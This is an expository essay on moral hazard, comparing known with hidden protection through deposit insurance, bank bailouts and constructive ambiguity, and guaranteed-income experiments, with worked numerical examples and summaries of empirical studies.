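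Now suppose the government guarantees the $1.28 and the $1.81, however many people withdraw. Waiting now pays better whatever anyone else does, so only the 25 who need their money take it out. The bank can pay everybody, and the guarantee costs the government nothing. (The bank could also announce that it will close its doors after the 25th withdrawal. But if the number of people in need varies, that will sometimes leave people without money they need.)

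A secret guarantee would work much less well. If all 100 depositors ran, the bank would stop every project and raise $100, and the government would have to cover the $28 shortfall. The depositors would get $128 in total, instead of the $168 they would get under a guarantee they knew about. A secret protector with plenty of cash could do better by lending the bank the $96 that the other 75 people wanted, so that their projects could continue. But it would have to do this in every panic, whereas a promise that depositors believe prevents the panic.

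This directly compares known and hidden protection, though only in a model, and known protection has the better outcome. The same reasoning applies to other harms that people cause by fearing them, such as shortages that begin when everyone rushes to stock up. A hidden guardian could supply more food, but it couldn't tell people that hoarding was unnecessary.

American history broadly supports the model. About 40% of the country's banks disappeared between 1929 and 1933, and Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* (2023) credits the federal insurance that Congress created in 1933 with making runs much rarer. Ben Bernanke says the insurance stabilised the banks at once. But the government had also closed every bank and promised to reopen only those it had inspected and found viable, so insurance may not explain all of the improvement.

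### The guarantee as a put option

In Diamond's example, the bank's investments are sound, and the only danger is a run. If the bank can choose how much risk to take, the guarantee also affects that choice. In 1977 the economist Robert Merton showed that a deposit guarantee works like a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if its value has fallen. If a bank's assets fall below what it owes depositors, its owners can walk away and leave the insurer to pay the difference.

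Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It can hold a safe asset that will be worth $100 million, or a risky one that will be worth either $130 million or $70 million with equal odds. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, before any insurance premium.

| | Safe asset | Risky asset, good year | Risky asset, bad year | Risky asset, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | 100 | 130 | 70 | 100 |
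| Depositors receive | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Owners keep | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The risky asset is worth no more on average, but it doubles the owners' expected payoff, and the extra $10 million comes from the insurer. The owners would even prefer some assets that lose money on average. An asset worth either $120 million or $40 million would average only $80 million, but it would still leave the owners with $15 million on average and cost the insurer an average of $25 million. The owners would never choose such an asset if they bore the whole loss.

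Without insurance, depositors who understood the risk would demand higher interest. They would need $110 million in a good year to make up for getting only $70 million in a bad one, which would cut the owners' average back to $10 million. Economists call this pressure market discipline. Insurance removes it because depositors get their $90 million either way. They no longer have a reason to run, but they also have no reason to check on the bank, so its owners take more risk.

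The insurer can restore the pressure by charging for risk. If it charged $10 million to insure the risky asset and nothing to insure the safe one, the owners would expect $10 million from either. With a flat premium of $5 million, they would expect $5 million from the safe asset and $15 million from the risky one, so they would have the same incentive to gamble as before. A regulator could also make the owners put in more of their own money. If the bank owed depositors only $70 million, the owners would bear the whole loss in a bad year and would expect $30 million from either asset.

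Risk-based premiums work only if the insurer can see what the bank is doing, so hidden action is as much a problem here as in other insurance. Farhi and Tirole (2018), in *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation*, argue that deposit insurance and supervision belong together, because guarantees cost the public less if the state also limits the risks banks take. The FDIC does both to some extent. According to Brookings, its premiums depend on a bank's size and how risky regulators judge it to be.

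### State schemes before 1933

Eight American states set up deposit insurance before the federal government did. Oklahoma began in late 1907, and Kansas, Nebraska and Texas soon copied the idea, followed a few years later by Mississippi, Washington and the two Dakotas. Gatch's *Selling Solidity* describes how member banks often advertised the guarantee to attract customers, some of them on their cheques. Hooks and Robinson's *Moral Hazard and Texas Banking in the 1920s* reports that nationally chartered banks could not join the Texas scheme. Researchers can therefore compare insured and uninsured banks that faced the same local economy.

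Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) found in *Stealing Deposits* that insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. Crop prices had soared during the First World War, and the Cato Institute's research brief on the study, also titled *Stealing Deposits*, reports that money flowed most strongly into insured banks in the counties where the price rises had the biggest effect. The banks mostly used the money to make new loans, as if prices would stay high. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured systems collapsed and depositors lost money.

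These depositors had less protection than they believed. The schemes relied on contributions from member banks, and no state had promised to make up a shortfall. Such a fund can cover the losses from one failed bank but not from dozens that have all lent against the same crops. The depositors therefore lost money partly because they felt safer than they were. A guarantee backed by taxes could have repaid them, but it would have given the banks just as much reason to gamble.

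Early schemes had mixed results. According to the Cato Institute, a Michigan fund that began in 1836 collapsed five years later without paying any of the creditors it was supposed to protect, but schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa did much better.

### Calm years and crisis years

Comparisons between countries cover many more banks, but countries differ in many ways besides deposit insurance. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2000; journal version 2002), Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit insurance tended to make banking less stable. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more, where the government ran it, and where institutions were weak. Klueh objected that countries do not adopt insurance at random. After correcting for this, Klueh found that insurance had only a moderate effect on the chance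 of a banking crisis and, if anything, made a crisis less likely.

Even in countries without explicit deposit insurance, people may expect the government to step in, so these countries don't show how banks behave without protection. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk-taking* (2013) reports that after their countries introduced insurance, banks let their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, fall by around 15% relative to assets. Large banks did not react. They may have already expected a rescue, in which case formal insurance would have changed little for them.

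In *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, a 2012 working paper published in a journal in 2014, Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu studied 4,109 banks in 96 countries, separating the calm years of 2004 to 2006 from the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. One of their measures was the z-score, roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. A higher score means a safer bank. After adjusting for factors such as bank size and national income, their estimates imply the following differences between banks in countries with deposit insurance and banks in other countries.

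| Protection in 2003 | Z-score, 2004–2006 | Z-score, 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit insurance, and depositors fully repaid after the last bank failure | 38% lower | 25% higher |
| Insurance without a limit | 51% lower | 28% higher |

We would expect this pattern if insurance both encourages gambling and prevents panic. Anginer and colleagues conclude that insurance did harm on balance, because the effect in calm years was larger. But that conclusion gives the two periods equal weight, even though a bank failure can do far more damage to others during a panic than in a calm year. Demirgüç-Kunt replies in the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* that steadying banks in a crisis is little comfort if generous insurance helped cause the crisis.

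The first row also reflects how completely a country protected its depositors more than whether it protected them at all. Fewer than a third of the observations in that row count as insured, yet the median observation comes from a country with the population and income of the United States. Most American banks therefore seem to be in the group without insurance, presumably because some large depositors had lost money in an earlier failure.

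The effect of deposit insurance on risk appears to depend heavily on supervision. Anginer and colleagues scored countries on whether supervisors could, for example, replace a bank's directors or suspend its dividends. Where supervisors had stronger powers, unlimited insurance had no detectable effect in the calm years on the risk that banks posed to the whole system, and it reduced that risk in the crisis. Where they had weaker powers, it increased the risk in both periods. The option model predicts something like this, but only about 2% of the observations came from countries with unlimited insurance, so the result may depend on a few countries. In addition, the score measures legal powers, which supervisors may not use.

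### Silicon Valley Bank

The United States had long supervised banks and charged them risk-based premiums for deposit insurance when Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, and their owners rushed to withdraw them. They had reason to worry, because according to Brookings, customers of IndyMac got back only half of their uninsured money when it failed in 2008, although those of Washington Mutual, which failed the same year, lost nothing.

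After the run, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen used an emergency exception in the law to cover every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which also failed that month. The FDIC estimated that the failures cost its fund about $16.1 billion and $2.4 billion, respectively. It proposed to recover the money by charging large banks a fee on their uninsured deposits, arguing that these banks had benefited indirectly from the decision.

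For the depositors, this was close to hidden protection. Their money turned out to be safe, but they did not know that when they decided whether to run, so the protection could not deter them. A full guarantee announced in advance might have prevented the run. But it would not have restored the value of the bonds, and it might have let the bank continue a bad strategy for longer.

The failure also casts doubt on how much market discipline uninsured depositors provide. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had large sums at stake and strong reason to check how the bank was investing them. But they exerted pressure mainly by suddenly withdrawing their money, after the bonds had already lost value.

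### The debate over the limit

The limit of $250,000 is more than enough for most households, but about 39% of American bank deposits were above it in March 2025. After the 2023 failures, the FDIC compared three options: keeping a limit for everyone, insuring all deposits fully, or giving business payment accounts much more cover than other accounts. It preferred the third option but admitted that this raised "significant, unresolved practical challenges", according to OBA's *FDIC posits ‘targeted’ coverage might be best option for deposit insurance reform* (2023).

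There is a good case for insuring company payroll accounts more fully than other deposits. A small company may need more than $250,000 in the bank to pay its staff, but it would struggle to judge the bank's loans and bonds. Insuring it more fully would therefore do little to weaken discipline on the bank, and would remove a reason to run.

In October 2025, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, introduced a bill to insure up to $10 million at midsize banks in accounts that pay no interest, which businesses commonly use for payroll. According to Brookings, supporters included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Elizabeth Warren. They argued that it would make runs less likely and help smaller banks compete with giant ones, whose customers already expect the government to step in. Critics replied that banks would make riskier loans and that their failures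 would cost the FDIC more. The FDIC told Congress that a higher limit might mean higher premiums, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*.

Mueller (2026) reports in *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill* that large banks dismissed the plan as "a solution in search of a problem". In March 2026 the senators returned with a narrower version, which would give the FDIC six months to choose a limit between $250,000 and $5 million. For ten years, banks with assets of $10 billion or less would pay nothing extra to offset the effect on the insurance fund, according to the bankers' group ICBA (2026).

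That exemption looks like a mistake if Merton was right. A small bank would get a more valuable option without paying more for it, and the option would be worth most to the banks that took the most risk. Limiting the coverage to accounts that pay no interest should help, since a reckless bank could not attract the newly insured money by offering high rates. Premiums may also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting them because its fund was in good financial health (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

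Large depositors can already get around the insurance limit by using banks that split their money among a network of other banks, so that each part is small enough to be insured. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes how these "reciprocal deposits" work. A law passed in July 2026 gave small banks more room to use them, which extends federal insurance without changing the official limit.

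The limit was still $250,000 in September 2026, when a group of community banks was planning to offer private insurance for larger deposits. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, notes that sceptics point to the patchy record of such efforts. Private insurers can't raise taxes if many banks fail together, and depositors who doubt that an insurer could pay still have a reason to run.

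## Bank bailouts and deliberate vagueness about rescue

Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers under published rules. A bailout saves the bank itself, usually with public money. Governments seldom promise one in advance, so banks have to guess how likely a rescue is. Some central banks deliberately leave this unclear, a policy known as constructive ambiguity.

### What banks do when they expect rescue

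Comparing rescued banks with other banks reveals little about whether the prospect of rescue encourages risk-taking, because only banks in trouble get rescued, and their trouble may come from bad luck. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, addressed this problem with German records from 1995 to 2006. Germany's banking associations run funds that put capital into struggling members. Local politics influenced which banks the funds saved but, Dam and Koetter argue, did not directly affect how much risk banks took. They used local political factors to estimate each bank's chance of rescue, then checked whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often.

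A rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue, roughly the gap between a poorly connected bank and a well connected one, raised the probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. An earlier version of the study, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), also tested whether supervisors could reduce this effect. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced it, and penalties helped somewhat, but warnings made no difference.

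A lawsuit over state guarantees for German savings banks provided a cleaner test. Until 2001, German governments guaranteed these banks so fully that they could not legally become insolvent. Commercial banks complained of unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees, which it did in stages up to 2005. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the savings banks responded by refusing credit to their riskiest borrowers. A control group of 877 other German banks showed no such change.

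A 2012 version of the paper by Gropp and colleagues uses the accounts of about 88,000 business customers. The average borrower's financial soundness score rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer. The changes were larger at banks that had gained more from the guarantee. This is good evidence that the guarantee had encouraged riskier lending, but some of that lending may have been worthwhile. The law requires savings banks to give local firms easy access to credit, and a risky loan to a small firm can benefit a town even if it is a poor investment for the bank.

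The American bailout of 2008 lets researchers compare banks that the government agreed to help with banks that it turned down. Its largest early programme put $205 billion into financial institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, found that approved banks went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities than similar banks that had been refused. They took most of this added risk within asset categories that the rules treat alike, so they looked safer to regulators while becoming more dangerous. In a 2012 version, Duchin and Sosyura estimate that, compared with refused banks, approved banks' capital rose by 13.6% relative to assets, but their risk of default rose by 21.4%.

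Some banks were approved for bailout money but never received it, and they increased their risk about as much as the banks that did. Learning that the government would back them, rather than receiving money, seems to have changed their behaviour, as the claim about a guardian predicts. But this evidence does not compare known with hidden protection, because approval probably raised a bank's real chance of a future rescue as well as its belief in one. Officials may also have chosen banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by using banks' local ties to politicians on the congressional finance committees, which affected approval.

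All these studies compare banks with more protection to banks with less, and the banks had some idea of how much protection they had. According to Esade's *Risky business*, a study of American banks from 1980 to 2014 by Del Viva and colleagues also found that bailouts encouraged the rescued banks to take more risk.

### Something to lose

A guarantee can also make a bank's owners more careful. Creditors who expect to get their money back charge less interest, so a guaranteed bank can expect years of good profits. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's franchise or charter value. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that owners with a valuable franchise avoid risks that might make them lose the bank. Gropp and colleagues acknowledge that we can't know from theory alone whether this effect outweighs moral hazard, though it evidently did not at the savings banks.

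For example, suppose a bank can either make a safe loan that earns its owners €4 million or take a gamble that is equally likely to earn €10 million or lose €8 million. If the gamble fails, the government covers the loss with probability *b*. The gamble is then worth an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 × (1 − *b*), or 1 + 4*b*, million euros. With no chance of rescue, it is worth only €1 million, so the bank prefers the safe loan. The gamble is better only if *b* is above 75%.

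If the bank has a franchise worth €6 million, which its owners lose when the gamble fails and nobody rescues them, the gamble is worth −2 + 7*b*. The owners then prefer it to the safe loan only if *b* is above about 86%. If the rescuer covers the loss but takes the bank away from its owners, the gamble is worth −2 + 4*b*, which never reaches €4 million. The table gives the gamble's value in millions of euros; the safe loan is worth 4.

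| Chance of rescue | No franchise | Franchise, and owners keep it if rescued | Franchise, and owners lose it even if rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last column fits the German finding that action against managers reduces moral hazard. A rescuer can promise to save a bank every time without encouraging it to gamble, if the people who choose its risks lose their jobs. Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, repeats a story in which a bank's chief executive asked Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, how he would answer a bailout request, and Volcker said he would be glad to discuss it with the executive's successor.

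### Safety in failing together

A bank's chance of rescue can also depend on what other banks do. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, start from the fact that some rescues help every bank at once. When a central bank cuts interest rates, it helps all the banks that rely on short-term borrowing. The cut also makes bad projects easier to finance and encourages the borrowing that leads to the next crisis. The harm from these side effects is about the same whether the cut saves one bank or fifty, so a central bank will accept it only if many banks are in trouble.

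Suppose ten banks without a franchise face the choice in the example. Each failure costs the public €8 million, and a general rescue costs €50 million however many banks it saves. The government will step in only if at least seven fail.

A bank that gambles alone gets no rescue, so its gamble is worth €1 million. If all ten take separate gambles, like ten tosses of a coin, a bank that loses has only about a 25% chance that six or more of the others have lost too, and its gamble is worth about €2 million. But if all ten make the same bet, such as on house prices, and it fails, they all lose together and the government has to save them, so the gamble is worth €5 million to each. When the other nine have made that bet, the tenth earns more by joining them than by making the safe loan.

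Farhi and Tirole show that banks in this position choose to make their risks as alike as possible. Ordinary finance theory predicts the opposite, since an investment that does well when everything else does badly is especially valuable. They quote Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup in 2007, as saying that while the music was playing "you have to get up and dance". American data offer some support, since Duchin and Sosyura found that approved banks added risk mainly by buying assets that rise and fall with the whole economy.

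Breaking up large banks would not help in this model, because many small banks that have made the same bet are as hard to abandon as a few big ones. Farhi and Tirole recommend requiring banks to hold more cash and similar assets, or limiting their short-term debt. A guardian that stepped in only when harm was widespread could also encourage people to take the same risks as others, since they would be safer sharing a large danger than facing a small one alone.

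### Keeping banks guessing

In the example, the bank's choice depends on what it believes *b* to be. If it puts the chance of rescue at 60%, it makes the safe loan and never needs rescuing, even if the government was certain to rescue it. If it wrongly puts the chance at 90%, it gambles, and half the time it loses money that nobody will replace. Constructive ambiguity, in which the authorities say nothing definite about whether, when or on what terms they will help, is attractive because doubt about rescue can deter a bank from gambling.

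It is hard to keep the bank believing that its chance of rescue is 60%. Suppose its failure would cost the public €20 million and covering its loss would cost €8 million. Once the gamble has failed, the government saves €12 million by stepping in. It could announce that it will roll a die and help only on a one, two or three, but if it rolls a five, it still saves €12 million by helping. This is time inconsistency again, and a bank that knows both figures will put its chance of rescue at 100% whatever the government announces.

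Dam and Koetter conclude that the authorities cannot credibly announce the odds of rescue and can only try to hide which kinds of bank they would save. Even that may not work for long, because banks can learn from past rescues which kinds get help, much as the researchers did. The German funds did not tell banks their chances of rescue, yet banks with better chances took more risk, as if they had worked them out.

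Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, asked whether leaving rescue partly to chance could be the best policy. Central bankers already favoured this approach, but little theory supported it. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer whose advice on bank panics they often cite, thought a central bank should announce its policy. In Freixas's model, closing a bank harms the public, while saving it subsidises the bank by repaying uninsured creditors.

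If the central bank can't commit itself, banks arrange their borrowing to get the most out of the expected rescue. If it can, the best policy is to save some banks for certain and others only with some probability, and a strict rule against rescue is almost never best. The example suggests why. Never rescuing anyone would abandon banks that fail for reasons unrelated to their lending, such as fraud by an employee, while always rescuing everyone would tempt all banks to gamble. A central bank that committed to saving just under 75% of failed banks would help most of the unlucky ones and still make gambling unattractive.

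Freixas adds, however, that the central bank should always save a bank whose failure would do too much harm, so the largest banks have no reason to feel uncertain. For other banks, help should usually depend on how much they owe to uninsured creditors, because a bank that owes them little is cheaper to save. The reverse can hold if those creditors monitor the bank effectively. Freixas also cites a survey by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and closed 31. A particular bank can infer little about its own chances from this average rescue rate of 70%.

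### Why caution weakens the threat

*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* (Eijffinger and Nijskens, 2012) models a bank and a regulator over two periods. The bank decides how much of its owners' money and how much cash to hold. Customers then withdraw a random amount, and if the cash runs out, the regulator decides whether to lend.

If the bank is sure of a loan, it holds as little as the rules allow. If it expects no help, it holds so much that lending to it becomes cheap. The regulator would then rather lend than let it fail, so the threat to refuse isn't credible. In the model's equilibrium, the bank holds an amount between these extremes, just enough to leave the regulator indifferent between lending and refusing, and the regulator lends with some probability.

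More surprisingly, the bank takes less care the more the regulator minds its failure. In the main illustration, a failure costs the regulator 10% of the bank's size, and the bank's investments pay off 70% of the time. By the model's formula, the bank's capital and cash then add up to about 53% of its size. If a failure cost 15%, the total would be only 30%. Real banks hold much less than either figure, so only the direction of the effect matters. Charging banks a penalty for being rescued helps, because the regulator can then rescue them more often without making them less careful.

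This assumes that the regulator sticks to its odds of rescuing a bank. Eijffinger and Nijskens suggest that a legal mandate or a reputation might hold it to them, or that banks might not know how much it minds a bank's failure. They leave open which of these would work.

A government's real uncertainty may discourage banks from taking risks more reliably than a promise not to rescue them. Nosal and Ordonez (2016) observe in *Uncertainty as commitment* that a government seldom knows at the start of a crisis whether one bank's trouble will spread. This gives it a reason to wait, and the delay harms the banks in the worst condition. Each bank therefore tries not to be riskier than its peers, which partly offsets the incentive to fail together.

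### When people guess differently

In *Ambiguity, Efficiency and Bank Bailouts*, Vinogradov (2007) points out that depositors, like bankers, have to guess whether a failed bank will be rescued, and that they may fear the opposite of what bankers fear. A small game illustrates this. A banker can invest in a risky but productive project or play safe, and a depositor can put money in the bank or keep it out. The regulator will either rescue failed banks or close them.

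A banker who invests does worse if the regulator rescues failed banks, because a rescue comes with a penalty. His average payoff is then −2, compared with 1 if the regulator closes them. Playing safe always gives him 0. The depositor prefers rescues. She gets 2 by staying out and 4 from a deposit if the regulator rescues failed banks. If it closes them, a deposit gives her 3 when the banker invests but only 1 when he plays safe.

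| What the two of them know | Banker | Depositor | Banker gets | Depositor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator rescues failed banks | Plays safe | Deposits | 0 | 4 |
| The regulator closes failed banks | Invests | Deposits | 1 | 3 |
| Neither, and both assume the worst | Plays safe | Stays out | 0 | 2 |

The regulator's policy in the last row could be the same as in one of the rows above. The depositor loses out only because nobody has told her and the banker what the policy is. Both this model and Diamond's model of a bank run compare protection people know about with equal protection they don't know about, and in both the known protection does better.

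The result depends on both players assuming the worst, and on a penalty that makes bankers afraid of being rescued. In the 2010 version, which allows for optimists, vagueness stops investment only when projects are risky enough, so it may do no harm in calm times. Vinogradov suggests that governments could publish the odds of a rescue, or tie rescues to an economic indicator everyone can see, so that bankers and depositors expect the same thing. This would not require a promise to save every bank, which Vinogradov does not recommend. Cordella and Levy-Yeyati, whose work Eijffinger and Nijskens discuss, also favour a clear policy, arguing that it can raise the value of a bank's franchise enough to outweigh the moral hazard.

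### Northern Rock and Lehman Brothers

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets largely stopped lending in the summer of 2007, it needed emergency help. On 12 September the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, warned Members of Parliament that rescuing banks that had taken too much risk would encourage others to do the same. The next evening the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank for support, and customers began to queue outside its branches. It was the first run on a British bank in roughly 130 years, according to *Lender of Last Resort Policy* (2020). On 17 September the government promised to guarantee all existing deposits at Northern Rock, and the queues soon disappeared.

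The stern warning had lasted five days. Customers had reason to run, since British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. They took the news that the Bank of England was helping Northern Rock mainly as a sign that it needed help, and they were frightened until the government made clear what it would do for them. People can be more alarmed when they know a protector has stepped in but not how far it will go than when they know nothing about it.

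US authorities helped JPMorgan Chase take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. In September they let Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, go bankrupt, though many creditors had expected another rescue. In *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System*, Lehman's collapse leads lenders to consider odds of rescue they had previously ruled out. Panic spread, and the government soon rescued the insurer AIG and later Citigroup, each more than once.

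Refusing to rescue Lehman does not seem to have taught other banks' creditors to be careful. Hett and Schmidt measured market discipline by how strongly the link between a firm's debt and its shares reflected the firm's riskiness. By this measure, discipline weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost vanished after Lehman's failure, especially for investment banks and large institutions. Creditors probably saw how much damage the refusal had done and concluded that the government would not dare to repeat it.

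### A vague protector and a hidden one

Governments also use ambiguity in military guarantees. A firm promise of help may lead an ally to provoke its neighbours, but refusing to promise any help may invite an attack on it. In *Constructing International Security* (2012), the political scientist Brett Benson argues that it is sometimes best to leave both the ally and its adversary unsure whether help will come, because the ally then bears some of the risk of its own aggression. American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supplying defensive weapons and keeping the capacity to resist an attack, but not to fighting. Supporters hope that this policy deters China from invading and Taiwan from declaring independence. But doubts strong enough to restrain Taiwan might also encourage China to attack.

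Ambiguity of this kind is very different from hiding the protector altogether. Taiwan knows that the United States exists, and banks know that there is a central bank, but neither knows whether help will come or on what terms. A vague protector can therefore still offer some reassurance and set conditions. A central bank can make banks hold more cash, charge them for being rescued, or warn managers that they will lose their jobs if their bank is rescued. A hidden protector could do none of this, because people can't respond to conditions they have never heard of.

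A hidden guardian would still have one advantage over a vague one because it would never need to bluff, a problem familiar from the Samaritan's dilemma. None of the bank studies tests this directly, since every bank in them knew that somebody might rescue it.

Even secret rescues could encourage gambling over time, much as a levee attracts houses whether or not people know it is there. If someone secretly covered every loss in the example, banks would see the gamble earn €10 million half the time and break even the rest, for an average of €5 million. The safe loan earns €4 million, so they would gamble without suspecting they had a rescuer.

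## Guaranteed income, social insurance and the will to work

Income support is a better test than bank rescues of whether protection makes people passive, because a person who expects support may stop working, while a bank that expects a rescue may lend recklessly but is unlikely to stop lending. Most of the studies compare people who know they will receive money with people who receive little or none. Recipients know about the payment in every study, but economic theory gives some idea of what hiding it would change.

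### Three ways that support affects work

Economists distinguish three effects of income support on work. Under the income effect, people who become richer take more free time, just as they buy more of other things they enjoy. The substitution effect occurs when support shrinks as earnings rise, which makes an hour of work pay less. Under the insurance effect, a guaranteed minimum makes it safer to retrain, move to another town or start a business.

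Suppose Clara earns €10 an hour and can choose her hours. The table gives her weekly income with no support, with a grant of €200 that she always keeps, and with a benefit that starts at €200 and falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns.

| Hours worked | No support | Grant | Withdrawn benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €200 | €200 |
| 20 | €200 | €400 | €300 |
| 30 | €300 | €500 | €350 |
| 40 | €400 | €600 | €400 |

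With the grant, Clara loses €100 a week if she cuts her hours from 40 to 30, just as she would with no support. If she still cuts them, it is because she is €200 richer and would rather have the time. With the benefit, the same cut costs her only €50. She receives no benefit at 40 hours, so she is no richer than before, but the smaller loss gives her a new reason to work less.

The benefit covers half of any earnings Clara loses, and her reduced effort is moral hazard. The grant covers none of that loss, so she gives up the full pay for each hour she doesn't work. Yudkowsky's AI that tops someone up to a million dollars is like a benefit withdrawn at 100%, while the one that gives a flat million is like a grant.

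Now suppose Clara could leave her 40-hour job to open a shop that is equally likely to bring in €900 a week or nothing. On average the shop pays €50 more than the job, but without support she would have nothing to live on if it failed. The grant gives her €200 if the shop fails and leaves the average gain at €50. The benefit also gives her €200 if the shop fails, but nothing if she keeps her job, so it raises the average gain to €150.

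The benefit can therefore encourage bad risks as well as good ones. A shop equally likely to bring in €700 or nothing would earn €350 on average, less than the €400 from the job, so opening it would be a bad risk. The benefit would raise the owner's average income to €450, which is more than the job pays.

Hiding the protector would remove some of these responses but not the income effect. People who get richer may work less wherever the money comes from, so Clara might still cut her hours if a guardian quietly arranged for her to have an extra €200 a week. But she wouldn't cut them to keep a benefit she had never heard of, and a safety net she didn't know about wouldn't encourage her to try something worthwhile, such as opening the shop.

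### The negative income tax experiments

Clara's benefit is a simple negative income tax. The US government began testing this policy in 1968, and Canada ran a similar experiment in Manitoba from 1974 to 1978. The largest American experiment enrolled 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver. It guaranteed about half of them a minimum income of up to $25,900 a year in 2013 prices for three or five years, and reduced their payments by 50 to 80 cents for each dollar they earned. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) reports that adults in these families worked about 12% fewer hours during the experiment.

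*What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) overturned, for couples, economists' long-held belief that the other experiments had found only small and mostly statistically insignificant effects on work. The original researchers in New Jersey had dropped about half of the 1,357 families, including couples who separated, and had ignored the first and last six months. In Manitoba, the government had closed the project without paying for any analysis. Riddell and Riddell collected missing paper records from an archive, which increased the number of couples they could study in Winnipeg by 65%, to 821.

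With the fuller data, women offered the negative income tax in New Jersey and Winnipeg were 17 to 26% less likely to work, and their hours fell by 32 to 36%. In Denver, both measures fell by 21 to 22%. Men responded much less, with falls of 6 to 10% in Denver, Winnipeg and the Pennsylvania part of the New Jersey experiment. Riddell and Riddell set aside the results from Seattle and from Gary, Indiana, because the families there did not seem to have been chosen at random. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* that their study has since appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

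These are large effects, but they combine Clara's two reasons for working less, since the families became richer and kept less of what they earned. The experiments also didn't compare support with no support, because many families in the comparison groups could claim ordinary welfare, and at the time those payments could fall by nearly as much as a recipient earned.

People who worked less for pay also did not always do less overall. In Winnipeg, families offered the negative income tax reported doing more work at home, and the women took part in more social activities. Women's satisfaction with how the couple divided household tasks was 27% higher than in the comparison group. A parent who swaps a poorly paid job for more time running a home may rely on the payment without being passive.

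### Payments that people keep when they work

Unconditional payments largely remove the substitution effect, because recipients keep the money however much they earn. The table lists some of the main programmes in rich countries.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch trial, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Employment down 4.1 percentage points, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
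| Compton Pledge, California | 695 low-income households | About $450 a month | 2 years | Moderately lower income apart from the payments |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | 400 mothers on low incomes | $333 a month | 6 years | No effect found on mothers' employment |
| German pilot | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No effect found on employment, about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
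| Alaska's dividend | All residents | About $2,000 a year | Every year since 1982 | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 percentage points |

The OpenResearch trial provides the most detail. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared its recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. For every dollar they received, households earned about 28 cents less, partly because recipients' partners also cut their hours.

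Vivalt and colleagues originally estimated that employment fell by 2.0 percentage points, but their January 2026 revision puts the fall at 4.1 points. The revised figure combines recipients' survey answers, which alone imply a fall of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to the state, which imply 6.6. Employers' reports miss much gig and contract work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

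Even in the revised estimates, hours and personal income fell by only about 5%. That is much less than the response in the negative income tax experiments, as we would expect if reducing the benefit as earnings rose had discouraged work there. The comparison is rough, though, because women's employment has changed greatly since the 1970s.

The German and American results are compatible, although the German one looks more reassuring. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, could rule out only changes in employment of more than five points in either direction, so a fall of four points could have gone undetected. Their recipients were aged 21 to 40 and not unemployed when the trial began, so we can learn little from it about people with a weaker attachment to work.

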